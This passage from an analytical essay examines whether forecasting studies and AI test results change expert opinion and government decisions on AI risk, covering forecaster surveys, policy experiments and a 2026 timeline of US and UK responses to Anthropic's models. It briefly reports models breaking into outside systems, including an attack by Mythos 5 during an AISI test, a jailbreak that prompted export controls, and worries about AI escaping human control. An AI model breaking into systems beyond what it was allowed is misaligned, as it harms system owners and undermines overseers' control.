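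The second group also took part in the most direct test of whether shared evidence changes minds about AI risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They did so before the results were known from a trial in which Hong and colleagues had novices attempt laboratory work.

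| Share of novices completing the core tasks | With the internet only | With AI models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial's result surprised most of the forecasters, so it should have been informative. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the result and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

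Estimates of the risk also moved noticeably closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts had run from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues suggest that both the trial and seeing other people's forecasts contributed to the convergence. Their design cannot separate the two, and people may move towards the group just because they dislike being the odd one out. A future study could randomly assign half the forecasters to see the trial's result and the other half to see only each other's forecasts.

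Uplift in the laboratory seems to affect these forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk, but only modestly. They said that if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. Someone who thinks few people want to start an epidemic, or that health services would contain one, can accept a large uplift and still consider the risk small. The forecasters who best predicted the completed trial did not differ much from the rest in their views on outbreaks. Their median estimate was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it.

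Experts agreed more about remedies. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### Nine months of AI progress

The release and use of new models also produce a large amount of evidence about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel lets researchers follow the same people over time. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that about half of the variation in forecasts in the panel's early surveys came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

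The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| Average forecast | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
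|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Both groups raised their forecasts, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs more. This is consistent with both groups responding to the same evidence, although nobody can say which evidence, and the superforecasters may simply have been deferring to the experts. Over the same nine months, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 points. The public probably did not follow test results closely.

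This convergence is about how much AI will matter. Experts who expect AI to be as important as electricity may still disagree about whether it will be wonderful or terrible, so the figures are not evidence that they have come to agree about danger.

The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, base part of their model on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that they moved their forecasts for human-level AI to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones again in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their team reported only slightly earlier dates but more confidence in its evidence. Measurements can evidently change the minds of people with strong public positions, at least about dates.

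### Unfamiliar arguments and undecided questions

Some experts may disagree about AI risk because they have never encountered the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. Respondents tended to fall into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw future AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent.

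The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Across the sample, 63% had either never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts is a good place to start. That may help, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the correlation does not show that reading makes people worried. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their views. The survey's low response rate is another reason for caution, and its sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

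The survey also shows that experts can agree on a priority while disagreeing about the reasons for it. About 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% said people generally overstate those risks.

Interviews can reveal more than surveys about which tests would settle an argument. The UK AI Security Institute paid Epoch AI to ask researchers about one of the most important disputes, whether AI will soon do AI research by itself, according to the institute's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. Their predictions differed widely, but they agreed that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also thought that a model able to solve the existing engineering tests would speed up AI research considerably. They wanted harder, more open-ended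 tasks and better measurement of reliability.

Researchers with different forecasts could agree on what to measure but may still disagree once the results are in. In a later set of interviews, The Attack Surface found that interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The most common reason for doubt was that general intelligence may need a breakthrough that gradual progress will not produce. A higher score on an engineering test would do little to change that view, because a sceptic can accept that models are now excellent engineers and still think they lack something essential to general intelligence.

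### Putting agreement in writing

People can also narrow a dispute without new evidence by working out exactly where they differ. In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published a joint statement by people who wrote *AI 2027* and by Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. The two groups had seemed to hold opposite views.

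Much of the apparent conflict between the two camps came from talking about different things. Both agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", a system far more capable than those of the time, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed about how likely that was. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should get better at tracking what the industry is doing. So both camps wanted more of the evidence that evaluation bodies produce, even though their forecasts were very different.

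The International AI Safety Report attempts something similar on a much larger scale. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on 96 experts, including people nominated by 30 countries. They agreed that AI was already causing some harms, including scams, sexual images made without consent and biased decisions, and that AI at the time was not capable enough to escape human control. They disagreed about how fast capabilities would advance. Some thought losing control of AI within several years was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The February 2026 edition still recorded disagreement among experts about how likely this was.

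The report shows which claims are no longer seriously disputed, but it is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, because a panel can agree on a text that describes its disagreements accurately. It would be better evidence of convergence if researchers came to agree on a disputed question after a particular test. That has not happened with the likelihood of losing control of AI.

A newer attempt includes many more Chinese contributors. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) has one Chinese co-lead and one based in Britain, and lists contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as the University of Cambridge and the European non-profit SaferAI. It says that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm. It concludes that catastrophic risks are still poorly understood,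 but that they call for tests of dangerous capabilities before release and for thresholds set in advance. It also calls for evaluations that different countries can compare and review. This is substantial common ground with Western safety researchers, although a disclaimer states that the findings do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

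## Whether test results change government decisions

Governments can act on a test result while researchers are still arguing about it, or ignore one that every researcher accepts. A result can affect officials in three ways:

- *It changes a belief.* A minister comes to think a danger is more or less likely than before. To show this, someone has to record the minister's view before and after, and ideally compare it with the views of similar people who never saw the result.
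- *It changes a decision.* The government does something it would not otherwise have done. The best evidence is a comparison with similar governments that did not receive the result. For a one-off decision, a record of what officials were planning beforehand is the next best thing.
- *Officials cite it for a decision they had already made.* They held the same position earlier, and would have kept it if the test had gone the other way.

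### Experiments on mayors and city departments

Economists have measured the first two effects outside AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments.

The first involved 764 officials, mostly mayors. They estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town, and most then learned the result of a real trial from another country. On average, those who learned the result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it, and about a quarter did not change their estimate at all. The officials showed no general tendency to discount unwelcome results, but they gave too little weight to sample size. By a rough Bayesian calculation, a trial with 11 times as many participants should have received 11 times the weight, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times. If ministers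 behave similarly, they may give a result based on ten attempts on a cyber range almost as much weight as one based on a hundred.

In the second experiment, which measured decisions, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on research into tax reminder letters. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors asked the municipalities whether they sent such letters. About 32% of the uninvited group did, and attending the session raised the rate by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The average effect across everyone invited, including those who did not attend, was about four points.

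Reminder letters are cheap and few people oppose them, whereas a law on AI testing has powerful opponents. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that the mayors responded to hearing about the idea rather than to the research. If so, a recommendation that cited no research would have worked just as well.

Even when governments gather evidence themselves, they often do not adopt what they tested. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested a new version of a message, such as a letter or email, for example to get more people to pay their fines. The cities later adopted the tested version in 27% of cases.

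| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New version did worse | 25% |
| New version did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| New version did significantly better | 30% |
| City already sent a message of this kind | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City had not sent one before | 12% (6 of 52) |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change, although 73 trials are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Adoption depended most on whether the city already had a routine for sending the message. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia, since changing the wording of an existing letter is easy but somebody has to organise a new one. When they asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

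No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI evaluations change what officials decide. The closest experiment is by Schiff and Schiff (2024), who emailed about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Some received a story about AI, such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the organisation sending the email. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control group, and expert information did no better. But engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, so the experiment measured attention rather than beliefs or decisions.

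Campaigners have more direct experience of persuading politicians, but their evidence lacks a control group. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings at which ControlAI, a campaign group, asked British politicians to support a public statement. Those who agreed to meet may already have been worried about AI, so the meetings may not explain any support they gave.

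### From Mythos Preview to the June order

There are no experiments on this question, so the best available evidence is the order of events. In spring 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an American administration that had opposed AI rules became more involved in testing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | David Sacks, a leading opponent of regulation, leaves the post of White House AI "czar" |
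| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release |
| By 17 April | AISI publishes its test results |
| April | Vice President JD Vance warns the heads of leading AI companies about the new models |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| By 13 May | CAISI's staff have taken the announcement down, on instructions |
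| 21 May | President Trump calls off the signing of an order on testing |
| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker version |

Vance is the best example of a changed belief. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Sarkariforms, reports that he warned against overregulation in Paris in 2025. After a White House briefing on Mythos, he was alarmed on the April call that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants.

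Nobody has published what was in that briefing, so it is unclear whether government tests contributed to it. By then, Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and CAISI was testing the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The briefing could have relied on CAISI's results, AISI's results or the company's own claims.

Anthropic's announcement is the most likely cause of the change. It came first, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the June order back to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve also called an urgent meeting of financial executives when Anthropic first revealed the model.

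AISI's tests probably made the announcement harder to dismiss. Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, and AISI could check this by comparing Mythos Preview with older models on the same tasks. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quoted AISI's finding that the model was a "step up", and also quoted Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, who said this warning was "more on the real side". But Sacks's reason was theoretical and did not depend on tests of Mythos. He argued that models that write better code will also be better at finding bugs, and so at exploiting them.

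The May agreements are weaker evidence than their timing suggests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not mention Mythos. It links the agreements to the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, both from 2025. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and talks with the three companies may well have begun before April.

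Politics strongly affected the order itself. ABC Color reported that Sacks's departure had left Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with more influence over AI policy. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then compared future oversight to new drug approvals, and colleagues quickly disowned the idea. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) describes a further dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should do the testing.

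The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before release. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning. The version Trump signed 12 days later allowed only 30 days. Test results cannot explain the cut, because Mythos Preview was no less capable by then and AISI's newer results that May were more alarming than its first ones.

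If AISI had found that Mythos Preview was no better than older models, sceptics in the White House would have had a good reason to drop the idea of an order. That is some reason to think the tests influenced the decision to issue one. But the decision was minor. CSIS argues that the order changed the administration's approach very little, because it was voluntary and most major developers were already giving CAISI access to their models.

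### Three days in June

A clearer case of a test result changing a decision came soon afterwards, though the government had not run the test. The Commerce Department imposed its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their launch. Fortune (2026) reports that the department acted because of research on a jailbreak. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after reviewing Anthropic's fix.

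A senior official gave Fox Business a reason for the export controls besides the research, saying that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problems seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). People also disagreed about what the research meant. The head of a cybersecurity company who had seen it told Fortune that it was not geared towards attacks. The government did not publish its directive, so outsiders could not compare its reasoning with the findings.

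That same month, Senator Mark Warner cited a government test of Mythos when he argued for mandatory evaluation before release. The Next Web (2026) notes that Anthropic had not disclosed what the test found. Citing the test may help persuade others, but it does not show that the result changed Warner's mind. Without the findings, listeners cannot judge whether the test supports his proposal.

### The autumn of promises

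Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and AISI reported the attack by Mythos 5 during an AISI test. The case for outside checks looked stronger than it had in spring. Yet on 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord that Trump called "self-policing".

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the companies' promises: internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. None gives CAISI or any other government tester a role. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

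The accord is voluntary, as the June order was, so it was less of a reversal than it may seem. The main difference is that the order invited government agencies to examine models, while the accord relies on the companies and on auditors they choose.

In a speech on 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major cyberattack on the country "likely, if not inevitable" and said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His department's plans were much vaguer. The Cabinet Office said it would explore strengthening a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, including against AI systems that escape human control, and look at how to identify and report near misses.

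Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes Polo's warning that any reporting duty might fall on the victims of an incident, such as hospitals, rather than on AI companies.

The government decided to extend two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own systems. It also began planning, with help from AISI and the NCSC, how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents.

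### Why similar evidence led to different decisions

The evidence differed somewhat between spring and summer. The spring results were about what a model could do to American banks and infrastructure. An obvious response was to get early access to the model and fix the weaknesses it found. Early access also gave agencies a tool they wanted, and the NSA was already using Mythos in April. The summer's incidents were about how models behave and how carefully companies test them, so the obvious response was to restrict the companies.

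Timing may have mattered too. AISI published its simulations of GPT-6 Astra only a day before the accord, and its replays of the Mythos 5 attack came out in October.

Trump said in May that he was postponing the order because the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the urgent task was to strengthen defences. His forecast held up fairly well, since by August China's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of building attacks. But the forecast supports early government testing as much as leaving American companies alone, because testing helps defenders learn what hacking abilities to expect.

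Opponents also worried about the burden of reviews. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a company that joins a 90-day review will release its model later than one that does not. They also note that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would mean about six models under review at once, compared with two for a 30-day review. That workload would be a serious problem for a testing centre with a few dozen staff, though a larger budget would partly solve it. Frazier and Rozenshtein still think the security benefits justify the burden.

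The two governments saw different limits to regulation. Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein replied that without a settled process the government would still intervene, but in a panic and unpredictably. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came less than three weeks after their article, suggest they were right. British ministers were more willing to discuss new laws, but Narayan pointed out that much of the technology is developed abroad. The Cabinet Office said it still had to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

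The inertia that DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities may explain part of the pattern. The May agreements and the June order extended testing that CAISI already did. The September accord resembles the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, and Britain's main legal proposal would amend an existing bill. Proposals that needed new procedures, such as licensing AI models the way governments license drugs, made no progress. These cases are few and easy to select with hindsight, but they suggest that a test result is more likely to change a decision if officials already have a procedure for acting on it.

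Elections can also change who makes the decision. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when companies use AI to build its successors with little human involvement. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.
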